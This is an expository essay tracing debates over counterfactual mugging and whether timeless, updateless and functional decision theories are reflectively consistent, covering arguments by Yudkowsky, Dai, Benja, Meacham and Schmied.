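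Such an agent also has a reason to avoid information. Suppose it needs an hour to install the new program on Tuesday evening, and someone offers to tell it immediately how the coin landed. If it listened and the coin had landed tails, it would abandon the rewrite and refuse to pay. The predictor can foresee this, so it would pay the agent nothing on heads. Listening therefore reduces the expected value of the deal from $4,950 to zero, and the agent would pay up to $4,950 to avoid hearing the result during that hour. Once the new program is running, hearing the result does no harm.

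### Predictions made before the rewrite

The causal agent values binding at −$50 on Tuesday evening because it treats the prediction as fixed. If the coin landed heads, it expects the same payout whatever it does now. If the coin landed tails, a commitment would cost it $100. It therefore binds itself only if the predictor has not yet made its prediction.

The successor that a causal agent would build in Newcomb's problem has the same limitation. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky calls this successor a "crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

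A TDT agent's successor does not need to base its choices on when the predictor read the agent's code. Suppose a predictor scanned the agent on Sunday and worked out what it would do on Wednesday. The Sunday code already determines how the agent will rewrite itself on Monday, so an accurate forecast must account for the rewrite. The prediction therefore depends on the output of Monday's decision, and the agent installs a program that takes one box even when the scan came first. By the same reasoning, it installs a program that pays in counterfactual mugging even if the predictor has already made its forecast.

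This depends on how the predictor used its scan. If it assumed that the agent would never edit itself, its forecast describes a program that is no longer running, and Monday's output doesn't affect it. The TDT agent would then agree with the causal agent that binding itself to pay is worth −$50. If the forecast includes the rewrite but is unreliable, the value of binding is somewhere in between, and binding is worthwhile if the forecast is right more than 50.5% of the time.

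Both successors treat what the agent learned before the rewrite differently from what it learns afterward, because neither original agent would commit itself to pay for a coin toss it already knew it had lost. The causal successor also has to distinguish predictions made before the rewrite from those made after it.

### A game begun before the agent existed

An agent's designers are in much the same position as an agent that is about to rewrite itself. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai looked for a decision algorithm that would never need special exceptions, and suggested "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI imagines that its creator had enough time and computing power to write a lookup table with the best response to every input the AI might receive. It returns the entry for the input it has received. In counterfactual mugging it pays, because when the creator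 was writing the program, a table with the entry "pay" gave the creator the highest expected utility.

Another participant asked whether an AI should pay in a counterfactual mugging that began before the AI existed. The predictor starts the game with the AI's creator, who knows nothing about it and has not yet written any code. Once finished, the AI learns of the game and hears that the coin landed tails.

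Dai at first thought the answer was clearly yes. The creator would have thought such a game very unlikely but, if one did happen, would have thought heads and tails equally likely, so a rule of paying had the higher expected utility.

The other participant replied that this depends on how the creator makes decisions. A creator that uses causal decision theory would reason that any prediction about the AI already exists. Writing "pay" into the table could not win the $10,000 on heads and would lose $100 on tails, so this creator would write "refuse". Dai agreed. In his account, the creator builds its own decision theory, prior, utility function and memories into the AI. The AI then refuses if the creator's theory prefers an AI that refuses.

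They did not discuss a creator who uses TDT, but its choice is easy to calculate. Suppose the creator gives probability *g* to a game of this kind being under way. If the predictor could foresee what the creator would write, its forecast depends on the creator's output. A rule of paying is then worth *g* × $4,950 to the TDT creator, compared with a loss of *g* × $50 for the causal creator. The TDT creator therefore writes "pay" even if *g* is one in a million. It would write "refuse" for this game only if it was more than 99% sure that the coin had landed tails.

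The same participant wondered whether the reasoning should stop with the creator. If some earlier agent created the creator, perhaps the AI should use that agent's beliefs instead. An agent's past selves also create its later ones, and it seems arbitrary to treat a programmer differently from a past self. The participant could not turn this intuition into a claim one could prove or refute. A TDT creator has no reason of its own to go further back, since it evaluates the lookup table using what it knows when it writes the table.

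### The April 2010 argument

Some advocates of UDT go further back and have the agent act on beliefs that everyone had given up long before it existed. The LessWrong contributor Benja argued against this in *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory* (April 2010), using a story about an AI and a button.

A million years ago, the predictor calculated a distant digit of pi. If the digit was even, the predictor worked out whether the AI would press the button. If it predicted that the AI would not, it destroyed the Earth immediately. Otherwise it spared the Earth and turned Alpha Centauri purple. If the digit was odd, the predictor built a device that will destroy the solar system if the AI presses the button.

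| | Digit is even | Digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| AI presses | Earth survives, Alpha Centauri is purple | Solar system destroyed now |
| AI does not press | Earth destroyed a million years ago | Earth survives |

Suppose the AI gives each column a weight of one half and does not care about the colour of a star. Each row then contains one world in which the Earth survives. The rows differ only in when the other world ends, and pressing the button gives that world an extra million years. An updateless AI with these weights therefore presses the button.

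But the AI's creator is alive and can see that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so both worlds with an even digit are impossible. An AI that presses the button will certainly destroy humanity. Benja thinks it would be a mistake to build such an AI, and asks whether anyone would want the AI to press the button if the predictor had used the *first* digit of pi, which everyone knows is 3.

Benja nevertheless supports updateless reasoning from now on. Benja thinks the best argument for it is that anyone who could edit their own source code would maximise their expected utility by becoming an agent that no longer updates. (Benja often calls this deciding "timelessly", although the rule is closer to UDT than to TDT.) That argument justifies acting on "your probability distribution today", but not making sacrifices for worlds that one had already ruled out before deciding to change. Benja concedes that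 picking an arbitrary date is less elegant than being consistent "all the way from the big bang on", but thinks the resulting agent is more likely to win in the worlds that remain possible.

The calculations above give this policy for a TDT agent. In the comments, Benja applies it to counterfactual mugging, saying you should build an AI that pays if you don't yet know that the winning side is counterfactual, but not if you knew before you decided to become updateless.

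A commenter rewrote the button story as one of Dai's world programs and showed how a designer might do this. If the designer has the AI value a universe with a purple Alpha Centauri no more than one in which the Earth is immediately destroyed, the AI gains nothing by pressing the button and leaves it alone. Benja preferred to have the AI's "mathematical intuition" assign a low probability to a purple Alpha Centauri. Either method builds the creator's present knowledge into the AI before it starts making updateless choices.

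Benja also explains why an agent shouldn't choose whatever looks best at each moment. Suppose the agent has to pay $1 before the toss to enter the counterfactual mugging. Entering and then paying on tails is worth $4,949 on average, so handing over the dollar looks best before the toss. After tails, refusing to pay looks best. An agent that enters and would then refuse loses its dollar every time, because the predictor foresees the refusal. Benja concludes that sticking to yesterday's beliefs is "the best of the bad alternatives".

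A TDT agent would avoid this trap if it could forecast its own refusal, because it would then value entry at −$1 and keep the dollar. It would still miss an opportunity worth $4,949, so it would pay almost that much for a rewrite that let it enter the game and keep its side of the deal.

Other commenters questioned whether a creator may use the fact of being alive. In the even-digit case, the predictor forecasts what the AI would do if a living creator had built it and it had been told that Alpha Centauri isn't purple. The AI in that forecast has the same inputs and reasoning as the real one, so it cannot tell from its inputs whether it is real. Benja replied that people who build an AI should use whatever they know at the time.

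By 2014 Benja had changed position and thought one should pay even if the losing result had been obvious throughout human history. Someone who reasons "I exist, so the coin must have landed the way I see" would reason identically in a world where they never existed but a predictor's forecast of their choice still had real effects. In that world their conclusion would be false and possibly disastrous. This is an argument against conditioning on one's own existence at all. It does not change what a TDT agent would install, because such an agent conditions on its existence, as on its other observations, before comparing programs.

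### A tournament that favours a causal agent

In counterfactual mugging, TDT agents want to rewrite themselves because they expect to learn something. In August 2009, Dai presented a case in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* where they want to do so even though they expect to learn nothing. He offered it as proof that TDT isn't reflectively consistent.

The predictor hosts a game for three players. Two are AIs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. One wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and the other wants staples, so neither cares about the other's goal. You design the third player. The two AIs receive its source code, and then the predictor picks two of the three players at random to play the prisoner's dilemma once, without telling them whom they face. The payoffs are:

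| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Player defects | 6 | 1 |

If you submit a causal agent, it will defect. Each TDT AI has a 1/2 chance of facing your agent and a 1/2 chance of facing the other TDT AI, whose choice will match its own. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 to a TDT AI. Defecting is worth only 1, because both possible opponents would then defect. So each TDT AI cooperates, and your causal agent gets 6 whenever the predictor picks it to play.

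If you submit a TDT agent, all three players cooperate and yours gets 5. Dai concludes that you should submit a causal agent whether you use causal decision theory or TDT yourself, because the AIs read the code you submit and respond to it. He adds that if you had to play in person, could rewrite yourself beforehand, and had enough at stake, you would switch from TDT to some rule that defects in this game. The two AIs cannot rewrite themselves, so your decision to rewrite yourself would not lead them to do the same.

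Yudkowsky objected that a TDT agent with a good reason to become a defector could simply defect. Dai answered that the purpose of the rewrite is to make the agent indistinguishable from one that was causal from the start, so that the AIs cannot respond to its having once used TDT. Nesov doubted that this would work, since an opponent that finds a causal agent in the game can still infer that it probably results from such a plan.

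In *Ingredients*, Yudkowsky defends his claim that TDT is reflectively consistent when only the type of decision affects the payoff. He replies to Dai that the two AIs respond to how your choice depends on theirs, not directly to your choice. An agent that always defects and an agent that matches its opponent therefore face different payoffs, so the game falls outside the class of problems the claim covers, though he still finds the case interesting.

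This reply does not cover counterfactual mugging, which appears to fall inside that class. The two cases also need different repairs. A rule that ignores the result of a coin toss does not help in Dai's tournament, because the causal agent has its advantage before anyone tosses a coin or observes anything.

Yudkowsky then asked whether the two AIs would tolerate a defector. They might adopt a policy of defecting whenever you submit a causal agent. You would then get 1 for a causal agent and 5 for a TDT agent, so you would submit the TDT agent. But carrying out the threat would also hurt the AIs. They don't know whom they face, so they would have to defect against each other too, and each would get 1 instead of the 2.5 it could expect by cooperating. Whether the threat works depends on whether you respond to their policy or they respond to your choice of player. Yudkowsky called this the problem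 of "who acts first" and had no solution.

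## Whether wanting a different algorithm shows a fault, from 2010

Before the toss in counterfactual mugging, a TDT agent would pay up to $4,950 to run a different program. An agent can have good reason to replace a sound rule, so this apparent evidence against TDT is not conclusive. Yudkowsky accepts this in his 2010 paper and tries to work out when wanting a different algorithm reveals a fault.

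### The Alphabetical Box

In his example of an innocent wish, a superintelligent being offers a parent two boxes. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. The being will kill the parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent chooses by taking whichever box comes first alphabetically. It can read thoughts, so if the parent takes box A in order to save the child, the parent has used the wrong method and the child dies. A human might be unable to save the child, but an AI with access to its own code could add an exception to its rule, so that at the hour of the test it chooses between labelled boxes alphabetically, without considering the consequences.

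This AI is reflectively inconsistent because it would rather run the amended rule. Yudkowsky finds no fault in its original rule of maximising expected utility, and would think less of a rule that did not lead the AI to make the change in such an emergency. A powerful enough being could punish any way of thinking, so if a rule counted as faulty whenever an agent might want to replace it, every rule would count as faulty.

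Doing worse than other people is not enough to show a fault either. In the gum problem, people with the dangerous gene die more often than people without it, whatever they choose, and they can foresee this. They may wish for different genes, but a different way of choosing would not help them.

### Problems that reward choices

Yudkowsky therefore limits the test to *decision-determined* problems, whose payoffs depend only on which choices the agent makes, not on how it makes them. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor cares only whether the agent will take one box. An agent that takes one box after a long calculation then does exactly as well as one that takes it because "one" comes after "both" in the alphabet. Nozick's original version does not quite qualify because, in a footnote, he has the predictor leave the opaque box empty if it expects the player to decide by tossing a coin.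 Yudkowsky drops this condition.

Past results cannot show that a problem is decision-determined. Suppose nearly everyone takes vaccine A and is ill for a week, while the few who take vaccine B are ill for a month. These results would make it seem that only the choice matters and that A is better, even if B's effect depended on genotype. B might cause a month's illness in people with one genotype and only a day's in people with another, and everyone who tried B might happen to have had the first. People who know they have the second would be foolish to take A.

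Yudkowsky's restriction therefore applies to the mechanism that produces the payoffs. Each step may depend on the agent only through its "decision-type", meaning the sort of choice it makes in a particular decision. In Newcomb's problem, two steps depend on the decision-type, once when the predictor fills the box and again when the agent chooses.

Causal decision theory does at least as well as any other rule on a narrower class of problems, in which payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. A causal agent never wants to bind itself in these problems. A causal theorist could say that only these problems are fair, since a decision rule is supposed to find the act with the best effects and should not be judged on the effects of predictions about it.

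Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver would spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue a traveller and wants $100 in return. A driver who leaves behind travellers who won't pay is only trying to make a profit and has no interest in rewarding irrationality. People constantly treat one another according to how they expect each other to behave, and if those expectations are even slightly accurate, the calculations of an agent using causal decision theory will be slightly wrong.

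### Gloria

Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria to show what success on decision-determined problems would require. She knows which payoff or gamble goes with each decision-type, and these pairings are the same for every agent. She picks the type with the highest expected payoff and makes the matching choice whenever the problem calls for one. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box.

Gloria is reflectively consistent because a different rule could improve her payoff only by changing her choices, and she already makes the choices with the best expected payoff. For the same reason, she gains nothing by binding herself in advance. She also needs no warning that a problem is coming. A causal agent named Reena, who can keep any resolution she makes, may know that she will face a Newcomb-like problem without knowing which one. Her best option is to resolve to act as Gloria would. If she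 extends that resolution to every decision-determined problem, she will decide as Gloria does in all of them.

Gloria's method covers only decision-determined problems that she fully understands. Yudkowsky offers TDT as a general theory that includes her method as a special case, and he writes that a TDT agent makes Gloria's choice on any decision-determined problem it fully understands. If so, a TDT agent never wants a different rule for such a problem. Its wish to rewrite itself before counterfactual mugging must then come from some feature of the mugging that puts it outside this class of problems.

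### Whether counterfactual mugging belongs to the class

Yudkowsky's 2009 claim that TDT is reflectively consistent seemed to need a further restriction, which the 2010 paper adds. A decision-determined mechanism may refer only to decisions that the agent "does definitely face" at some point. Newcomb's problem meets this restriction because the agent does eventually make the choice that the predictor responds to in advance.

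In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands heads, the agent makes no choice, and the predictor pays according to how the agent would answer a request it never receives. Before the toss, the agent has only a 50% chance of facing the decision that determines its payoff, so the problem falls outside the class under the literal wording.

The claim that TDT matches Gloria then survives, because it does not apply to this problem. But the excuse used for the Alphabetical Box does not work here, because the predictor's behavior does not depend on how the agent reasons. An agent that always takes the alphabetically first option would choose "pay" over "refuse" and expect $4,950, just as a UDT agent does. Anyone who excuses TDT has to argue instead that it is unfair to judge an agent by a choice it never gets to make.

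The restriction also excludes too much. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, the driver leaves a traveller in the desert if the traveller would not pay, so that traveller never has to decide whether to pay. The problem therefore violates the restriction, though Yudkowsky uses it as his best everyday example of why an agent should consider more than the effects of acts. One could readmit it by counting a traveller's plan for what to do in town as a decision that every traveller faces. But every agent in counterfactual mugging also has a plan for what to do if the coin lands tails, so this change would readmit that problem too.

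Another repair would count a decision problem as fair if the agent's choices alone, and not chance, determine whether the agent faces it. This includes the hitchhiker and excludes the mugging. However, it also builds into the definition of fairness the distinction TDT relies on, between facts that depend on the agent's output and facts that do not, so TDT's success on fair problems would be much less impressive.

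If the class instead includes counterfactual mugging, the decision-type "pays on tails" is worth $4,950 and "refuses on tails" is worth nothing. Gloria picks the first type and pays even after she hears that the coin landed tails. A TDT agent, unlike Gloria, refuses, so by the paper's own standard its wish for a different rule reveals a fault.

This verdict depends on where the problem begins. If its description starts with the announcement of tails, paying means losing $100, so Gloria refuses too. She pays only if the description includes the toss and she keeps using the original probability of heads after learning the result. Choosing where Gloria's problem begins is much like choosing a prior for a UDT agent, and the paper gives no rule for choosing the starting point.

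### Envying the options without endorsing the choice

Some causal theorists reject the test even for problems that are clearly decision-determined. Yudkowsky quotes a dialogue from a 1999 book by the philosopher James Joyce, in which Rachel and Irene face a version of Newcomb's problem. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the account of each player who seemed likely to refuse an extra $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and has the $1,000,000, while Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets nothing else.

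Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses the money. Rachel admits she does, but denies that this makes her choice a mistake. She knew she was the type who takes the money and that the psychologist knew it too, so $1,000 was the most she could get. When she wishes to be like Irene, she is wishing for Irene's options, "not sanctioning her choice".

Yudkowsky replies that Rachel's envy differs from a gene carrier's. She wishes only that she were the type of person who refuses the $1,000, not that she had Irene's genes or way of reasoning. Everyone of that type gets the million, whatever their reasons. He contrasts this with a predictor that hates the followers of some theory Q and leaves their box empty whatever they would choose. They would gain nothing by refusing the $1,000, and their poverty would not count against their theory. Rachel can accept all this and still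 say that her type is already settled when she chooses, so the reply will persuade only people who think a choice can determine what someone predicted earlier.

A TDT agent could use Rachel's defence in counterfactual mugging, where it is more convincing. Irene is richer than Rachel after nearly every game. But in counterfactual mugging, if two agents have both seen tails, the one that pays is $100 poorer, so the one that refuses has no reason to envy it. Over 1,000 games, an agent that pays can expect to gain $4,950,000, while one that refuses gains nothing. That whole advantage comes from games in which the coin landed heads and neither agent made a choice.

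One can go further and argue that refusing is correct. After tails, paying cannot cause the agent to receive $10,000, is not evidence that it will, and does not logically imply that it will. *Disentangling four motivations* presents this view for the version that depends on a digit of pi, where an agent that knows the digit can say that "the way to win is not to pay". It also describes updateless choices as ones that are, roughly, bad by the agent's current lights. On this view, the agent was right to want to bind itself before the toss and is right to refuse afterwards, because it has since learned something true and a good decision rule should let its preferences change with the evidence.

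Advocates of paying can reply that when the coin lands heads, an agent that would have refused receives nothing, while one that would have paid receives $10,000. Since the toss is the same for both, the first agent receives nothing because of its disposition, not bad luck. Defenders of refusing can answer that this agent made no choice on heads that anyone could criticise. The two sides disagree about how much the heads case should count once the coin has landed tails.

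### When a change of mind is a fault

The 2010 paper gives some support to the view that learning excuses the change. Yudkowsky explains dynamic inconsistency with Newcomb's Soda, a problem in which experimenters randomly give each subject one of two sodas. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and subjects who drink it later receive $1,000,000. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and comes with no such payment. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

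An evidential agent at the ice-cream counter expects $900,000 if it chooses chocolate and $101,000 if it chooses vanilla, so it takes chocolate. Before drinking, though, committing to a flavour gives it no evidence about which soda it will get. Committing to vanilla is then worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000, so the agent would pay up to $1,000 to be held to vanilla.

The agent could argue that this is consistent, because the same choice is better news at one time than at the other. A causal agent could likewise say that taking one box has different effects before and after the prediction. Yudkowsky rejects both excuses because an agent that eats vanilla gets the same outcome no matter when it decided to, and agents want good outcomes rather than good news or a particular kind of causal link.

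A supporter of UDT might try to reject TDT's excuse in the same way, arguing that the change in expected value shouldn't matter because an agent that pays on tails gets the same outcome whether it decides before or after the toss. But Yudkowsky limits his conclusion to agents whose preferences change "without having learned new information", and the TDT agent has learned how the coin landed. By this definition it is not dynamically inconsistent, although it is still reflectively inconsistent before the toss, because it would rather run a different rule.

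### Blaming the inability to bind

Another defence admits that the agent loses something but blames its circumstances. The philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne developed it in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004) for puzzles with infinitely many choices. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10.

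Taking any single piece cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so Eve is better off taking each piece whatever she does about the rest. She therefore takes them all and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she would commit to some large but finite number of pieces and stay in Eden with most of the apple. The three philosophers see no defect in Eve's reasoning and hold that some situations "exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind".

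The same defence can be made for TDT. On this view, the agent's willingness to pay for a binding contract before the toss shows only that binding is useful.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham disputes the defence in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009, published in a journal in 2010). The defence rests on what he calls the Binding Principle, the idea that a theory's counterintuitive results do not count against it if they arise only for agents that cannot bind themselves.

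A betting example shows how much the Binding Principle would excuse. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose that bet. An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, because if it hears "win" it would rather win $2 than $1, and if it hears "lose" it would rather lose $1 than $2. On average, it loses $7 over the ten games. A causal agent ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and gains $7 on average. The evidential agent would do as well as the causal one if it could bind itself before the announcements, so its losses would not count against it under the Binding Principle.

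The principle protects causal agents less than it protects TDT agents. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast before a causal agent was born, binding could not affect the forecast, so even a causal agent that can bind itself takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A TDT agent would still bind itself as long as it did not know how the coin had landed.

But if the first thing a TDT agent ever learns is that the coin landed tails, it will decline to bind itself to pay, even though it can, because doing so would cost it $100. Since the agent is able to bind itself, the Binding Principle does not excuse its refusal, and anyone who defends the agent has to argue that refusing is correct.

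### Meacham's reply

Meacham objects that a problem in which the agent can bind itself is a different problem, so the fact that Eve would do well in it does not make her choices in the original any better. The paper compares this with a story in which Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit and is waiting for him there. The man would have an even chance of survival if he could decide by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict, but this does not tell him what to do without one. Omniscience would also be useful, but a theory still has to give good advice to agents that lack it.

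A weaker principle seems reasonable to Meacham: if *no* rule can avoid a bad result without binding, the result should not count against any particular rule. But another rule can avoid these results. Call a function that assigns an act to every possible decision problem a comprehensive strategy. Meacham's "committal" rule evaluates a strategy *S* by

Value(*S*) = Σ *c*₀(*w* if *S*) × *u*₀(*w*)

- *w* is a way the world might be.
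- *c*₀(*w* if *S*) is the probability that the agent's *initial* beliefs give to *w* if the agent follows *S*.
- *u*₀(*w*) is how much the agent initially valued that world.

The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present situation. It does what it would have bound itself to do, even if it never had the chance to bind itself or never thought to.

If the agent initially thought heads and tails equally likely and expected the prediction to match its strategy, paying on tails raises a strategy's value by $4,950 times the initial probability of meeting the predictor. The committal agent therefore pays. Meacham's draft dates from May 2009, three months before Dai posted his updateless algorithm on LessWrong, and the two proposals agree on this problem. Meacham's proposal has no counterpart to Dai's world programs or to TDT's logical decision node, and the reader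 can interpret its "if" causally or evidentially.

Meacham also makes reflective consistency more precise. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utilities of whole decision algorithms, so one could show reflective inconsistency only on particular problems. Meacham calls a rule *self-recommending*, for given beliefs and desires, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the rule ranks highest. A rule may reasonably fail this test if the agent expects to forget what it knows, change its desires or disobey the rule. None of these exceptions applies to a TDT agent before the toss. It values paying on tails at $4,950 but foresees that it will carry out a strategy worth nothing, only because it will learn how the coin landed.

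People often ask Meacham why it is reasonable for an agent to act on its initial beliefs when it now has better ones. Part of the answer is that the agent still uses what it has learned, because a strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief, much as Dai's urn agent gave different answers after different draws. Meacham also finds the question hard to state fairly. If "reasonable" means whatever maximises expected utility by present beliefs, anyone who asks the question has already assumed that the committal rule is wrong. If they are asking why anyone should accept the rule, the answer is that people should accept it to the extent that its advice seems correct. That standard helps with Eve, since hardly anyone wants her expelled, but it does not settle counterfactual mugging, where people disagree about which advice seems correct.

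The committal rule also has some odd implications. Consider an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and stay sober, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably drink. It is also unclear which beliefs count as initial. They could be the first ones the agent ever had, the ones it ought to have had with no evidence, or those of an ideal reasoner in its place. Meacham offers a variant that uses the agent's present desires and its present estimate of its initial beliefs.

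### Whether a good rule should need binding

Yudkowsky gives another reason for preferring a rule of this kind. McClennen distinguished sophisticated choosers, who foresee that they will change their minds and use resources to prevent it, from resolute ones, who stick to their plans. Sophisticated choosers such as Odysseus will often do worse than agents that never change their minds, because ropes and contracts take resources. A resolute agent can do without them, but Yudkowsky thinks it better still to use a rule that gives the same choice at every time, because the agent then needs no resolve.

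Resolve is also a less secure foundation, since philosophers dispute whether a rational agent can act on a resolution against its present preferences. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Chrisoula Andreou surveys arguments that it can. Some philosophers argue that it may be rational not to reconsider a plan, and others that it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when doing so means choosing an act the agent does not prefer.

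Yudkowsky uses the argument against causal decision theory, but it also applies to TDT. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent gets no warning, so it has no chance to bind itself. A UDT agent pays anyway and has the better expected result before the coin toss.

The two cases differ in what the agent gives up by changing. Yudkowsky points out that an agent that starts to take account of predictions loses nothing on problems without predictors. An agent that stops updating also behaves normally in most situations, but in others it must rely on a prior it can no longer correct. For example, if it once expected to meet the predictor who rewards refusers, it may keep refusing after learning that this predictor isn't coming. A TDT agent that rewrites itself can at least use everything it has learned up to that moment. The argument for a rule that needs no binding is therefore weaker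 against TDT than against causal decision theory, unless someone can say which prior the rule should use.

### Keeping a commitment to one's past self

The two sides may also mean different things by "rational". In a recent LessWrong post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied suggests leaving the question of which choices are rational to academic decision theory, and treating updateless behaviour as a matter of loyalty to one's past self.

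The post starts with a blackmail case in which a near-perfect predictor threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless its victim pays $100. The predictor loses a little by making the threat, so it threatens only people it expects to pay. Anyone would gain by committing beforehand not to pay. Since nobody can list all such situations in advance, Schmied proposes one "great commitment", made as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. Someone who has made it might think it irrational to pay Parfit's driver after reaching town, but still pay.

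On this reading, a TDT agent that refuses may not be reasoning badly. It may be right that refusing is best by its present beliefs, but it lacks a commitment to act otherwise. Schmied counts it as an advantage of commitment theory that agents following it pay in counterfactual mugging when the coin is deterministic, as Nesov's is, whereas agents following a version of functional decision theory modelled closely on TDT do not.

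To test the idea, Schmied adapts a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill. The last person in the universe faces two transparent boxes and must take one. The right-hand box will cover the room in glitter, which will take hours to clean. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn the person to death. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there only if it expected the person to choose the right-hand box on seeing a bomb. Its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

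Committing beforehand to the left-hand box rather than the right-hand box replaces an almost certain cleaning with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. This is better for anyone who thinks that burning to death is less than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. Someone who makes this commitment and then sees the bomb is the victim of an extremely rare error, and has to choose death to keep the commitment.

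Critics of functional decision theory consider this recommendation absurd. Schmied does not deny this, but finds it easier to imagine someone dying for a commitment than sincerely believing that the left-hand box is the rational choice. Whether people could keep such a commitment is a question for psychology. A commenter on the post thought that someone who actually faced the bomb should clearly abandon the theory.

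Dai objected to the proposal because he did not want to concede that we "should force our future selves to be irrational" before ruling out a more elegant account, in which an agent simply does what is rational at every moment. Schmied answered that one could speak of two facets of rationality, one for choosing and one for commitment. Dai worried that this would persuade more people in the short run but make the concept of rationality more confused.

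Another reader accepted the split that Dai resisted, commenting on Schmied's own site that the algorithm it is rational to adopt does not output the rational act. The reader compared this with the dispute over whether to judge single acts or general rules by their results. Rachel would probably agree. Schmied disagrees, and says in the post that he prefers a different reading to the commitment one. He thinks the commitment reading eventually fails because nobody can explain why an act like taking the bomb is correct without making claims about what exists, such as whether the alternative worlds are real.

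The reading also has a gap that matters for TDT. If an agent first considers the great commitment after learning that the coin landed tails, it has no promise to keep and nothing to gain by making one that covers this toss.

### Four reasons to act as UDT says

*Disentangling four motivations* asks what could persuade someone who does not already use UDT to behave as it recommends, and finds four answers. An agent may have committed itself in advance, may care about what happens in worlds it has ruled out, or may suspect that it is the predictor's simulation. The remaining possibility is to reject every theory that updates and adopt UDT directly. These motives lead to different behaviour:

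| Reason for paying | If the agent first hears of the deal after tails | If the "coin" is a digit of pi that the agent has always known |
|---|---|---|
| It committed itself earlier | Pays, if it made a general commitment before it learned how the coin landed | Refuses |
| It cares about worlds it does not observe | Pays, if it gives enough credence to a world where the coin landed heads | Refuses, unless it cares about impossible worlds |
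| It may be a simulation | May pay | Unclear |
| It rejects theories that update | Pays | Depends on whether it also ignores known mathematical facts |

Only the last motive implies that TDT's way of choosing is mistaken. An agent can use TDT to commit itself in advance, and unusual values or doubts about the coin can lead it to pay without changing its decision rule.

According to the post, the case for rejecting theories that update has some force, but mainly because of problems about observers and copies. An agent that updates needs a rule for what to infer from its own existence, and the known rules have strange implications and can lead agents to accept sets of bets that are sure to lose. A commenter replied that anyone who forms beliefs faces this question, and that drawing no conclusion from one's existence is also an answer with strange implications. None of these difficulties arises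 in an ordinary coin toss with one agent and no copies, so they give that agent little reason to ignore the result of the toss.

Another commenter suggested thinking of updateless behaviour as a bargain. Suppose one possible agent knows that a digit of pi is odd, a second believes it is even, and a third doesn't know. The first agent considers the second impossible, so it has no direct reason to care about it. But the third has reason to care about both, and the first may have reason to cooperate with the third. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that has seen tails would pay because it has an agreement with its earlier, ignorant self, which had a stake in both results. This explains whose interests the payment serves, but not what an agent that cares only about money it can still receive would get in return.

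## Whether updateless agents keep their own rules, up to 2026

A TDT agent that expects to meet the predictor wants to become an agent that chooses policies using a fixed set of beliefs. If that new agent also wanted to rewrite itself, the first rewrite would do little to settle which theory it ends up with. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that an agent using Yudkowsky's next theory would have no reason to give it up.

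### Functional decision theory and observations

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps TDT's central idea, that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its own decision computation. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the rule as

argmax over *a* of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

- P is the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of how things depend on one another, logically as well as causally.
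- x is what the agent has observed.
- FDT(P, G, x) is the variable for the rule's output on those inputs, and "do" sets it to the act *a* by intervention.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value.

Their formula for causal decision theory also has "observation = x" to the right of the bar, so a causal agent conditions on what it sees. In FDT, the observation only determines which variable the agent sets. The agent sets FDT(P, G, tails) if it hears "tails" and FDT(P, G, heads) if it hears "heads".

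In counterfactual mugging, the predictor's forecast depends on the first of these variables. If P still gives each side of the coin a probability of 0.5, setting the variable to "pay" is worth $4,950, so the agent pays. Adding "observation = tails" to the formula makes paying worth −$100, so the agent refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not fully rule out the second reading. For Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, their formula includes the term "observation = full". But they value taking one box at $990,000 plus a small sum from cases where the predictor errs and the box is empty. An agent that had conditioned on a full box would have excluded those cases, compared $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, and taken both boxes. Their arithmetic follows the general formula, so "observation = full" looks like a slip.

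The paper also leaves doubt about P, the agent's model of the world, which it says might be a distribution "updated on her observations thus far". If an agent uses such a distribution in the formula after hearing "tails", heads already has probability zero, so the agent refuses to pay, even though the formula itself doesn't condition on anything.

Their explanation of the transparent boxes does not resolve this. They say that an agent should consider that it might have observed something different if its action had been different. TDT already allows for this with a full box but not with a coin toss, so the two theories agree about the box and may still differ about the mugging:

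| How the agent treats observations | Sees a full transparent box | Hears "tails" in counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on none of them (FDT's formula, with P from before the observation) | Takes one box | Pays |
| Conditions on all of them | Takes both boxes | Refuses |
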